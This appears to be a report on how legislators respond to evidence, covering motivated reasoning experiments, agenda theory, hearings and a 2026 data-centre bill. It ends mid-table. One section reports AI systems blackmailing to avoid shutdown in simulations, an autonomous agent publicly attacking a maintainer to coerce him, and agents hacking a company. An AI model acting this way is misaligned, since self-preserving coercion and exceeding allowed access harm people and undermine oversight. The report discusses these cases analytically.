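The odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 75 per cent is odds of 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio, used earlier for alarming transcripts, is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The motive is positive if the reader would like the claim to be true and negative if she would like it to be false. If she only wants the right answer, the motive is zero and the formula becomes Bayes's rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief.

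Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI model is dangerous, so her log-odds are 0. She then sees a test result that is three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. This should add the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, to her log-odds and move her to 75 per cent. But if she wants the model to be safe, and this motive is as strong as the evidence, it subtracts 1.1 and she stays at 50 per cent.

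| Reader who sees the same test result | Chance of danger before | Chance of danger after |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only the right answer | 50% | 75% |
| Wants the model to be safe | 50% | 50% |
| Wants the model to be dangerous | 50% | 90% |
| Wants only the right answer but starts as a sceptic | 10% | 25% |
| Wants only the right answer but distrusts the source | 50% | 57% |

The sceptic in the fourth row still thinks the model is probably safe, but her log-odds have shifted as much as the first reader's. Two people can therefore see the same evidence, still disagree, and both be reasoning well.

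The last row assumes that a dangerous model fails the test 60 per cent of the time and a safe one 20 per cent, which gives the ratio of 3. The reader thinks there is an even chance that the source would announce a failure whatever the result, so she expects an announcement 80 per cent of the time if the model is dangerous and 60 per cent if it is safe. This lowers the ratio to about 1.3.

Distrust and motive have different effects when the same source reports that the model passed. A reader who distrusts the source should lower their estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from 50 to 33 per cent, just as a reader with no suspicions would, because a source that always raised the alarm would not have reported a pass. A reader who wants the model to be safe drops to 14 per cent. Reasonable distrust depends on what the source would say whatever the result, while a motive depends on the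 conclusion, whoever reports it. In practice the two mix, because people who dislike a conclusion look harder for reasons to distrust the source.

### Danish councillors and the two suppliers

In November 2014, researchers in Denmark emailed all 2,445 of the country's city councillors, and 954 took part in a survey. Early in the survey, councillors said whether they preferred public or private suppliers for public services, an issue Danish parties have long fought over. Later they saw figures on how many users of two suppliers were satisfied and had to say which supplier had done better. The researchers told them the figures were fictitious, so there was no source to distrust.

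The tables gave numbers of people, so councillors had to work out the percentages. To use invented numbers, 168 satisfied parents out of 200 is a better result than 300 out of 400. One supplier always had about 84 per cent satisfied users and the other about 75 per cent, so there was one right answer.

Some councillors saw the suppliers labelled only A and B, and 73 to 77 per cent of them answered correctly, whatever their views on the private sector. Others saw the same figures with the suppliers labelled public and private. Among those with the strongest views, an estimated 84 to 98 per cent answered correctly when the figures favoured the side they preferred, but only 38 to 61 per cent did when the figures favoured the other side. The bottom of that range is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Poor arithmetic can't explain the difference, because attitudes had no effect when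 the labels were neutral.

The bias appeared with schools and, a little less clearly, with road maintenance, a less political subject. Danish citizens who took the same test showed a bias of similar size.

A third experiment tested whether more evidence would overcome the bias. The researchers gave councillors the success rates of two rehabilitation centres for one, three or five kinds of injury, with one centre always ahead by about the same margin. When the private centre did better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and strongest opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one kind of injury to 50 with five. The gap also grew when the public centre did better, but that increase could be due to chance. Earlier work on voters, by contrast, had suggested that people accept the facts once they have seen enough evidence.

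With the extra evidence, councillors who liked the answer went from about 77 to 92 per cent correct, while those who disliked it barely changed. It is safer to conclude that more evidence did not help the people who most needed it than that it made politicians more resistant.

The formula suggests this could happen in two ways. If a reader's motive counts only once, enough evidence eventually outweighs it. Five independent results with a ratio of 3 each would take the reader who wants the model to be safe from 50 to about 99 per cent. But if she finds a new objection to each result, she stays at 50 per cent however many she sees. The councillors behaved more like the reader who keeps finding objections, although the experiment measured how they read a table, not what they came to believe about suppliers in general.

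The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Some councillors may have drawn on their wider experience of public and private services, which would be sensible in ordinary life, though they were asked only about the figures. Others may have used the label as a shortcut. Nothing depended on their answers, and most of the councillors are part-time local politicians.

In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the team, expect evidence to prevail in the long run. They argue that few politicians, at least in Denmark, can stay credible while denying unambiguous evidence year after year. The experiments didn't test this argument.

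### Asking politicians to explain themselves

Legislators regularly have to defend their views in committees, debates and interviews. Ordinary people often think more carefully when they know they will have to explain a judgement, so some scholars had suggested that requiring politicians to explain theirs could reduce their bias. A related Danish study tested this idea with 889 councillors and 2,109 members of the public.

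The task was the same, but with elderly care suppliers. The researchers told some participants beforehand that they would have to write an argument they could use in a discussion with someone who thought the other supplier was better. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers among people with the strongest views.

| Group | Figures fit their views | Figures clash with their views | Gap |
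|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no explanation needed | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Politicians, explanation needed | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Public, no explanation needed | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Public, explanation needed | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

Having to explain themselves made politicians more biased. It seems to have made the public less biased, although that change on its own could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that the two groups reacted differently.

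The politicians weren't being lazy. In a separate experiment with 718 councillors, those who had to justify their answer spent 29 seconds reading the figures, compared with 24 seconds for the others. They may have used the extra time to build a case for what they already believed.

Experience in office seems to matter. The request to explain affected only councillors who had served at least five years, and made no difference to those elected the year before. The experienced councillors cited the figures when they liked them. When they didn't, they more often turned to considerations outside the table, such as fairness or staff training. Earlier research found similar behaviour among left-leaning politicians, who usually ranked pupils' well-being above academic results but reversed the order when public schools did better academically.

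The researchers' explanation is that voters and colleagues punish politicians for changing position, so politicians learn to respond to a request for reasons by defending the position they already hold. The researchers had not planned to compare politicians by experience, which makes that comparison weaker evidence. The two Danish studies are also not independent, because both invited the same councillors in the same month.

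If the explanation is right, a public hearing is a poor place to change an experienced legislator's mind about an AI test. A private briefing before she has commented on the record should work better.

### Officials who did change their minds

Other officials have moved their beliefs towards the evidence. Most of the Brazilian officials Hjort and colleagues studied did so when they saw research results, and the US officials in Nathan Lee's survey accepted expert findings even on partisan issues.

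Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured how much people changed their beliefs in response to evidence. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. The policymakers, about a fifth of the sample, were programme officers and ministry staff from governments around the world, not elected politicians. The rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

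Participants guessed how much a programme, such as cash payments to poor families, would raise school enrolment. They spread their guess over a range to show how sure they were. Then they saw the results of two further studies, which the researchers varied at random, and guessed again.

In the model behind the analysis, a person moves her estimate a fraction k of the way toward a new result. k is larger when she was less certain beforehand and when the result is more precise. If a ministry official expects a gain of 3 percentage points and k is a half, a study that finds 5 should move her estimate to 4, and a study that finds 1 should move it to 2.

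Vivalt and Coville found that people updated more on good news than on bad. They describe this as reading every result as slightly better than it is, by a median of about half a point among policymakers. The official, who starts at 3, would then read a 5 as 5.5 and rise 1.25 points to 4.25, or read a 1 as 1.5 and fall only 0.75 points to 2.25. This is also a motive term, but a mild one that shifts the evidence without cancelling it. Aid staff and researchers were not reliably less biased than policymakers.

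Participants also paid too little attention to margins of error. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six typical studies, participants would expect a programme to work about 9 per cent better than an unbiased reader would, and would be too sure of that estimate. Giving them sample sizes instead of margins of error helped, and anyone who writes up an AI evaluation could easily do the same.

The evidence changed decisions as well. The researchers asked 308 participants to divide real money between cash payments, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one randomly selected participant's choice. Participants who saw cash payment results that were one percentage point higher gave cash payments a share of the money that was 7.1 points larger. Those who saw less precise results gave cash payments a share that was 8.4 points smaller.

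These officials differed from the Danish councillors in several ways. Civil servants at a workshop on school enrolment had no campaign promise to protect, and people who go to such workshops probably like evidence. Their mistakes could also hurt someone, if only the families who would get the money. A Brazilian mayor who misjudged tax reminder letters would lose revenue, while a Danish councillor who misread an invented table lost nothing and kept a view that his party had held for decades.

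Partisanship alone doesn't explain the difference, because Lee's topics were partisan too. He told officials what experts had concluded, whereas the Danish councillors had to work out the answer themselves, which made it easier to reach a wrong answer that suited their politics.

In an experiment, US state legislators who received letters warning that false statements could damage their reputations and chances of re-election were less likely to get a bad rating from fact-checkers afterwards. But the letters may have changed only what the legislators said in public. Nobody seems to have tested whether such risks also change how politicians read a table of data.

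### Sacks and the blackmail experiment

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, rejected the blackmail experiment that had worried Representative Dunn. He told an interviewer in spring 2026 that the researchers had reworked the prompt over 200 times to get a headline and built a scenario in which "blackmail was really the only logical result". He called the study irresponsible and said that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild", according to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*.

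Some of this doubt is reasonable. Aengus Lynch, a co-author of the study, wrote of "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude" in a post quoted in the forum thread *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* states that everything happened in simulations and that the company had seen no such behaviour in real use. A long search for the right prompt makes the result weaker evidence, as does picking one transcript from a thousand runs, and Sacks was right to discount it as evidence about everyday use.

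But Lynch went on to say that the same prompts had produced blackmail in every other leading model the team tried. The researchers had tuned the prompts on Claude, so the tuning explains Claude's behaviour better than that of other companies' models. A reader who discounted the results only because of the tuning would still have given some weight to those from the other models.

One interview can't show whether Sacks overlooked this, ran out of time or preferred not to raise it. His response to evidence that wasn't staged would be more revealing. Anthropic (2026) describes one such case. After a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected an autonomous AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This is a single anecdote, and the coercion falls short of blackmail, but someone who objected only to staged scenarios should give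 it some weight.

Sacks has also questioned the motives of AI companies that warn about AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring people to get rules that suited it (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, he suggested another motive, writing that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack (WVIA, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

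A company that wants rules to hold back its rivals has a reason to exaggerate the danger, but a company that fears being sued over a cyberattack must think the attack is possible, so its fear is some evidence that the danger is real. Sacks seems to have partly accepted this, because he also wrote that he would support a company that slowed down over models it found frightening.

### AI risk as a party issue in 2026

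On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, President Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse" (Business Standard, *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*).

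Vance's suspicion makes sense if the rules would help the companies that asked for them. If the rules would ruin those companies, as Trump said, the request is a costly signal, which makes the warning more believable by Potters and van Winden's reasoning.

Basu (2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*) argues that Trump recast a long technical debate in the language of his other political fights. Trump listed AI fears with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Sacks had already described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Business Standard reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, answered that the danger was "very real, despite what Donald Trump has to say".

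Statements like these could change how politicians read AI tests, as the words "public" and "private" changed how politicians read the Danish tables. A Republican who reads a test result as a table of numbers one year may read it the next as a claim that the president has called a hoax. Democrats have a motive too, because voters' worries about jobs, data centres and electricity bills had made AI a useful campaign subject for them. A member who already wants AI laws for those reasons may accept a frightening demonstration without asking how many runs it took to produce.

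Research on climate change, Trump's own comparison, suggests that more evidence about AI could widen disagreement. In a study whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change*, people who strongly believed in man-made warming and favoured an international agreement changed their beliefs more after unexpectedly bad news than after unexpectedly good news, while doubters did the reverse. A mix of good and bad news can therefore push the two groups further apart, and AI evaluators publish both alarming and reassuring results.

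By mid-September 2026, the parties in Congress had not split as neatly as their leaders' remarks suggest. Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought the United States would lose the race to China, a view he could hold while still believing the danger was real. Several Republicans were working with Democrats on AI safety bills, some of which came after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The Republicans included Jay Obernolte, Nathaniel Moran and Mike Lawler in the House, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and usually a Trump ally, had joined a Democrat a year earlier in proposing that the government test advanced models.

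Nobody seems to have published a survey from 2025 or 2026 comparing Republican and Democratic legislators, or their staff, on AI risk. The evidence therefore consists of speeches and bills, which come disproportionately from members who already care about the subject. This evidence suggests that AI risk was becoming a partisan issue in the campaign for the November 2026 elections, mainly through the president's statements, while the lawmakers who worked on it most still crossed party lines.

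Legislators' public statements may also divide by party faster than their private beliefs. A Republican who contradicts the president may lose votes in the next primary, while repeating the word "hoax" does no political harm unless a disaster follows soon. A Republican could therefore assess the laboratory result without motivated reasoning, believe it, and still keep quiet.

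## Why attention and hearings seldom lead to votes

Legislators who take a danger seriously and say so in public still have to get a bill through Congress, where most bills fail. In 2021 and 2022, members introduced about 15,000 bills and joint resolutions, and about 360 became law, a little over 2 per cent. In 2023 and 2024 they introduced more than 16,000, and 274 became law, under 2 per cent. These figures understate what Congress does, because members often introduce the same bill in both chambers and leaders fold many small bills into large ones. They also overstate it in one respect, because some of the laws only name post offices.

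### How a problem reaches the agenda

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon did almost 250 interviews with congressional staff, officials and lobbyists who worked on US health and transport policy. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that run largely independently of one another:

- The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to think they should do something about, because a figure is getting worse, a disaster has happened or an existing programme is failing.
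- The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists draft, criticise and revise for years, often before anybody in power wants them.
- The politics stream consists of elections, changes of leadership, the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

A worsening problem or a new president can be enough to draw attention to a subject. Kingdon thought a law was much more likely when all three streams (problems, policies and politics) joined, which happens in short periods he called policy windows. People who have worked on a proposal for years wait for such a window, then present their proposal as the answer to whatever problem has just come up. A window can close because nobody has a workable proposal ready, because attention moves elsewhere, or because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, even if all they did was hold a hearing.

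Critics say the theory is hard to test because, in hindsight, anyone can find three streams that met behind a successful law. It is more useful as a checklist. An AI risk demonstration can add to the problem stream, but other people have to supply a drafted bill and a majority that wants it.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found that a US policy usually changes little for years while a small group of officials, committees and interest groups runs it and most people accept the group's description of its purpose. Then attention surges, the description changes, and the policy can shift a lot quickly. In the 1950s, Americans mostly heard about civilian nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and progress. By the 1970s they were hearing about accidents and waste. Opponents who had failed to persuade the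 pro-industry committee in Congress went to other committees, the courts and state regulators, and the industry lost control of nuclear policy.

Changing a law takes so much effort that Congress tends to put it off and then do a lot at once. Suppose a law falls one unit further out of date each year, and members will revise it only when it is ten units out. Nothing happens for nine years, and in the tenth the law moves ten units. Someone who studied any one of the first nine years would conclude that attention had no effect. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen 2003) found a similar pattern. Hearings and bill introductions, which take little effort, changed fairly smoothly from year to year, while budgets had long runs of tiny changes and a few enormous ones.

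If no law passes within a year of an alarming AI test, that is therefore weak evidence that the test made no difference. The theory is no reason to expect a law either, because supporters of any failed cause could make the same argument.

### Which disasters led to laws

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the events most likely to start one of these surges. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The last condition matters because groups that benefit from keeping the subject quiet have no time to prepare.

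His book compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) added aviation security. The results of these events differed widely.

| Event | What followed in Congress |
|---|---|
| San Fernando earthquake, 1971 | A law on reducing earthquake damage, but only in 1977 |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Many hearings and no major nuclear safety law |
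| Bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, 1988 | An aviation security law in 1990 |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 |
| Hurricanes Hugo, 1989, and Andrew, 1992 | Relief money and hearings on the slow federal response, but little on preventing damage |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | A new aviation security law within ten weeks |

Birkland explains these differences by whether an organised group was ready to use the event. A community of engineers and geologists had been asking for a federal earthquake programme for years. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so members mostly discussed how quickly hurricane aid had arrived. The size of the disaster doesn't explain the differences, since Hurricane Andrew destroyed tens of thousands of homes, while the Exxon Valdez spill did not directly kill anyone on land.

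Many organised groups were active after the Three Mile Island accident, but supporters and opponents of nuclear power were evenly matched. Supporters said the safety systems had worked, since the accident released little radiation, while opponents said it had nearly been a catastrophe. Most of the change came from the federal nuclear regulator, which tightened its rules on training and emergency planning.

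The oil spill law depended on more than the spill. Congress had argued for about fourteen years over who should pay for spills, so draft texts were ready when the tanker hit the reef. The main dispute was whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The Senate had just chosen a new majority leader, George Mitchell of Maine, who had defended the states' right to go further. The final law preserved that right and passed both chambers without a vote against. Because Mitchell became leader shortly before the spill, it is hard to say how much the spill alone contributed, and Birkland's other cases are too few and too different to show which condition mattered most.

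A laboratory demonstration of AI risk meets only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It can reveal the possibility of greater harm, but it hurts nobody. Researchers also choose when to publish it, so the companies concerned have time to prepare a response.

### Taking a position instead of passing a law

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew considers what members of Congress would do if they cared only about re-election. He lists three activities: making their names known, claiming credit for benefits and taking positions. A member can plausibly claim credit for a bridge in her district. But she is one of 535 members, so few voters will believe that she personally produced a national law, and few will blame her if it fails. Voters can easily see which side she took, though, and Mayhew wrote that "the position itself is the political commodity."

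So a member who is worried about AI, or whose voters are, can give a speech, question a witness sharply and introduce a bill. Those steps bring her most of the electoral benefit she can get from the issue. Negotiating for months to pass the bill would add little, and a compromise might even hurt her by making her position less clear.

Mayhew's assumption is deliberately too simple. Members also want to make good policy and gain influence among their colleagues, as Richard Fenno found in his work on congressional committees, and they do pass difficult laws. Mayhew himself argued that Congress keeps working because it rewards party leaders and members of the most powerful committees with prestige for looking after the institution. His simpler assumption applies best to members who have neither a leadership post nor a particular interest in the subject, which is most members on any given bill.

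Two Senate votes on repealing much of the Affordable Care Act provide an unusually clean test of whether senators vote differently when a bill can become law. In December 2015 the Senate passed a repeal bill that everybody knew President Obama would veto. In July 2017, when the president would have signed it, nearly the same text failed 45 to 55. Seven Republicans voted no, including six who had voted yes in 2015. Between the two votes, their voters, their party and the evidence on health insurance changed much less than the chance that millions of people would lose coverage.

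Frances Lee explains in *Insecure Majorities* (2016) why party leaders now hold so many votes on messaging bills, which they bring forward to put a position on record and don't expect to become law. Democrats controlled the House for 40 years until 1995, and Republicans who expected to stay in the minority had good reason to bargain for what they could get. Since 1980, control of at least one chamber has seemed within reach at most elections. Each party therefore wants to show voters how it differs from the other, and a minority that helps pass popular laws helps the majority stay in power. Lee documents that congressional leaders also hired more communications staff over the same period.

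A messaging bill can still show leaders how many members support an idea and keep a draft ready for a policy window. But a member's vote for it is poor evidence of how she would vote if the bill were about to take effect.

### What happens at hearings

Committee hearings are the most visible way Congress takes in evidence. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) covers 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. Researchers from universities and think tanks ranked high in how much analysis they offered, as opposed to opinion or description. Committees chose witnesses partly on party considerations, such as what they wanted the hearing to achieve and whether the other party held the presidency.

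The majority party on a committee chooses most of the witnesses, so the committee's leaders usually know roughly what they will hear. A hearing is therefore a good way to publicise a finding the chair already accepts, but it is less likely to show her that she was wrong.

Members also use hearings to grandstand, or send political messages. This can get them on the news even when they can't amend a bill. Ju Yeon Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021) covers 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016. Park had people judge whether a sample of members' statements sought information or mainly sent a political message, then trained a computer model on those judgements to score the rest. Members grandstanded more when they had little power over legislation, for instance when they were in the minority and the other party held both Congress and the presidency.

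Voters seem to reward grandstanding. Park's *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* (2023) found that House members who grandstanded more tended to win a larger share of the vote at the next election. She found no similar reward from political action committees, which follow legislation more closely than most voters do. Members who grandstand may also campaign harder in other ways, which could explain part of the gain. Still, the result fits Mayhew's argument well.

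Legislators say that hearings inform them but seldom change their votes. *Hearing from all sides* (Moreland-Russell, Barbero and colleagues, 2015) reports on 2012 phone interviews with 862 state legislators, drawn from a random sample, about how testimony influenced their decisions. Of these, 81 per cent described it as at least somewhat influential or as influential under some conditions, and only 2 per cent said it had no influence. The most common effect they described was greater awareness of an issue. Others said that testimony helped them decide or led them to do more research. Only 6 per cent said that it changed their vote.

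The 6 per cent figure may be too low. The interviewers asked an open question and summarised each answer, and the researchers counted an effect only if the legislator had clearly mentioned it. The other 94 per cent did not deny that testimony had ever changed a vote, and some who said it affected their decisions probably had votes in mind. The figure could also be too high, because legislators like to seem open-minded and nobody checked their answers against what they did. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that testimony can shift as many as 30 or 40 votes in the US House, which would decide many close bills.

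When the researchers asked what made testimony influential, legislators most often mentioned the witness, especially her credibility and knowledge of the subject. "It doesn't take long to sort out the liars," one legislator said. Nearly half mentioned the content, such as accurate and unbiased data. Few mentioned personal stories, although the experiments on anecdotes suggest that people don't always know what influences them.

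A hearing might still matter if it convinced the public of a claim and the public then pressured Congress. Witnesses face questions, and most testify under oath, so voters have some reason to trust testimony more than a press release. *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan 2010) tested whether testimony is more persuasive in four sets of experiments. In the first, interviewers phoned 514 Americans in the winter of 2005–06 and described arguments over four issues, including private Social Security accounts and withdrawal from Iraq. Some people heard that officials had made a claim in a press release, and others heard, in otherwise identical wording, that they had made it in testimony before Congress.

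Opinions hardly differed between the two versions on any issue. Nyhan got much the same result when he told people that the witness was an expert, mentioned the oath, or added a picture of a witness being sworn in. An earlier study by the political scientist Arthur Lupia found that sworn testimony made people's predictions about air traffic control more accurate, but such effects were rare across the whole set of experiments.

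The experiments used one-sentence descriptions, and in the first experiment the claims came mostly from partisans whom many listeners would have discounted anyway. Someone who watches an engineer testify for two hours might react differently. Still, the experiments make it unlikely that a claim becomes more persuasive just because a news report mentions that a witness made it before Congress.

A hearing can still help a bill. Staff may redraft a clause after a witness finds a fault in it, and some of the state legislators said that testimony had led them to write or amend bills. But many committees have held hearings on AI safety without a bill under consideration, so there was no text to improve.

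### Where a popular bill stops

A bill can have most of the public and most of Congress behind it and still fail at any of several points:

- The committee's members often asked to serve on it because their districts depend on the industry concerned, and without the chair's support a bill usually goes no further. A bill on a new subject such as AI may fall to several House committees, any of which can slow it down.
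- The majority party's leaders in the House rarely bring up a bill that would divide their own members. A majority of the House can force a vote by signing what is called a discharge petition, but members of the majority party who sign it are openly defying their leaders.
- If a single senator refuses unanimous consent, the majority leader has to use cloture, which takes several days for the motion to take up a bill and several more for the bill itself. Leaders won't spend a week of the Senate's time on most bills.
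- A united minority of 41 senators can defeat cloture and so stop almost any ordinary bill.

Popularity helps least with the first two, because a chair or a leader can block a bill without a recorded vote, and voters can't easily find out who did it.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

In 2026 Americans were angry about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models and other online services. Electricity prices had risen 39 per cent in five years, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026), and many people blamed the companies building data centres. The Associated Press found that about six in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, supported limits on new data centres.

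On 16 September the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The bill addresses who pays when a power company has to build new plants and lines for a very large customer. TechRadar's *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* says the bill's standard would cover sites drawing 100 megawatts or more and make them pay for the upgrades even if they later pulled out.

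State regulators did not have to adopt the standard, however. They only had to start considering it within one year and finish within two, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). A state could comply by holding proceedings without adopting the standard.

The Senate sponsor of a similar bill, Jon Husted of Ohio, asked for unanimous consent to pass the House version. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, instead proposed his own bill, which would have federal regulators require large customers to pay. Ohio's other senator, also a Republican, objected to Heinrich's bill, and neither bill passed. On 30 September the Republican leaders tried to end debate on the motion to take up the House bill, but the vote was 57 to 43, three short of the 60 they needed. Four Democrats voted in favour.

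Each side accused the other of campaigning. Husted was in a difficult re-election race against Sherrod Brown, who called him "the face of data centers". A memo from his own party's Senate campaign committee described the issue as the "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill a "toothless messaging bill". John Thune, the Republican leader, said it was hard to see why Democrats would block something so popular except to deny Republicans a win before an election.

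Evidence supported both accusations. Republicans had scheduled the vote as one of the last before senators left to campaign. They had also paired it with a ban on stock trading by members of Congress, which included voter identification rules that Democrats were sure to reject. Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026) also reports that Democrats knew passage might help Husted.

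Thune's argument relied on the House result, but a vote of 417 to 3 on a bill like this is very weak evidence of what members want. The bill could win votes from members who thought data centres should pay all their costs and saw it as a first step, members who thought the states should decide, and members who wanted to protect data centres and saw that the bill would hardly affect them. All of them would also have preferred not to explain a no vote to voters seven weeks before an election.

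An observer learns little from a yes vote about whether a member wanted data centres to pay their full costs. Suppose 99 per cent of members who wanted this would vote for the bill, and 97 per cent of members who didn't. The likelihood ratio, used earlier for alarming transcripts, is 99 divided by 97, or about 1.02. An observer who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a particular member wanted full payment should raise that to 50.5 per cent after she votes yes.

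House and Senate Democrats also faced different choices. The House minority normally can't stop a bill that the majority supports, so a House Democrat who voted no would have taken a political risk and achieved nothing. Senate Democrats had enough votes to block the bill and hold out for a stronger one, so they could vote against it even if they shared the House Democrats' views entirely.

Husted said that the bill was the only way to act before the election, and he was probably right about the timing. But a photograph in Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026) shows four senators, including Heinrich, at a news conference the same day, presenting a much larger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Two Democrats and two Republicans who helped to lead the relevant Senate committees had negotiated it. The bill had nearly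 500 pages on speeding up permits for energy and construction projects, and one part dealt with data centres. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) describes how that part would direct federal regulators to require large data centres to cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades they need. Heinrich's office, citing a consultancy, estimated that data centres would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years under the bill, about $35 billion more than under existing policy.

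The larger bill passed after the election, and President Trump signed it on 3 December, as the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) records.

| Date in 2026 | Vote | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | House, Ratepayer Protection Act | 417 | 3 | Passed |
| 30 September | Senate, whether to take up that act | 57 | 43 | Failed, 60 needed |
| 19 November | Senate, the larger permitting bill | 62 | 33 | Passed |
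| 1 December | House, the larger permitting bill | 249 | 176 | Passed |

The House voted almost unanimously for the version that required nothing of data centres, but split on the one that made them pay. At least about 150 members must have voted for the first and against the second, since only three had opposed the first and few had missed the vote. Most of them were Democrats, who voted 165 to 46 against the larger bill, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026).

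These members had not changed their minds about data centres. The larger bill also weakened environmental reviews and limited lawsuits against projects, and critics said it undermined the rights of Native American tribes. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that some Democrats wanted to wait until the new year, when their party would control both chambers and could get better terms. So the second House vote doesn't show what members thought of the data centre charge either. The four roll calls alone provide almost no evidence on that question, although Congress had just enacted the charge.

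Schumer's vote for the larger bill fits his claim that he had wanted a mandatory rule all along. But Husted had lost his seat by then (CBS News, *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats*, 2026), so any wish Schumer had to deny him a victory was gone. The votes are consistent with either motive.

Kingdon's account fits the outcome better than the floor speeches do. Public anger about electricity bills gave legislators a problem to solve, and after the election both parties had less reason to deny each other a success. The permitting proposal had been negotiated for years, and its authors included the leaders of the committees that could have blocked it. The charge on data centres became law as part of that bill, and it probably could not have won 60 votes in the Senate by itself.

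## Experiments that measured how legislators act and vote

Roll calls like those on data centres record how members voted but not why. Researchers can learn more about the reasons by giving information to a randomly chosen group of legislators and comparing what they do with what the others do. Most of the experiments described so far measured only what officials said or believed, and the outreach trials counted research language in bills and posts. Only a handful of experiments have counted cosponsorships or votes, nearly all of them in US state legislatures.

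### Why there are so few

Legislatures are small, which makes it hard to detect a briefing's effect on a vote. Suppose researchers brief 50 randomly chosen members of a 100-member chamber on a bill that splits the chamber evenly. Luck alone will typically make the two groups' yes votes differ by about 10 percentage points, so researchers can't distinguish a real effect from luck unless the gap reaches about 20 points. The briefing would have to shift votes by about 28 points for them to have a four-in-five chance of detecting its effect, which is far more than anyone should expect.

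Legislators also talk to one another. If a briefed member convinces an unbriefed friend and both switch their votes, the two groups look the same even though the briefing changed both.

Close votes are rare too. When nearly everybody supports a bill, even good information about it can change few votes. Some legislators are also too important to assign at random. In *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023), a lobbyist let the researchers randomly choose which legislators would get his material, except for party leaders, because he had to reach all of them. The experiments therefore tend to leave out the people who decide whether a bill gets a vote.

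### Telling legislators what voters want

In summer 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that these legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want to follow their voters more closely than they normally manage to.

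Butler and Nickerson's comparison assumed that members kept the results to themselves. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the votes assuming that information also passes between legislators with similar ideologies, and estimated that the total effect was about twice as large as first reported. Other researchers trying to replicate this found a coding error that had made all legislators equally similar, and Coppock (2017) published a correction. The figures below are changes in the probability of voting for the bill, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

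| Effect on votes for the bill | First estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
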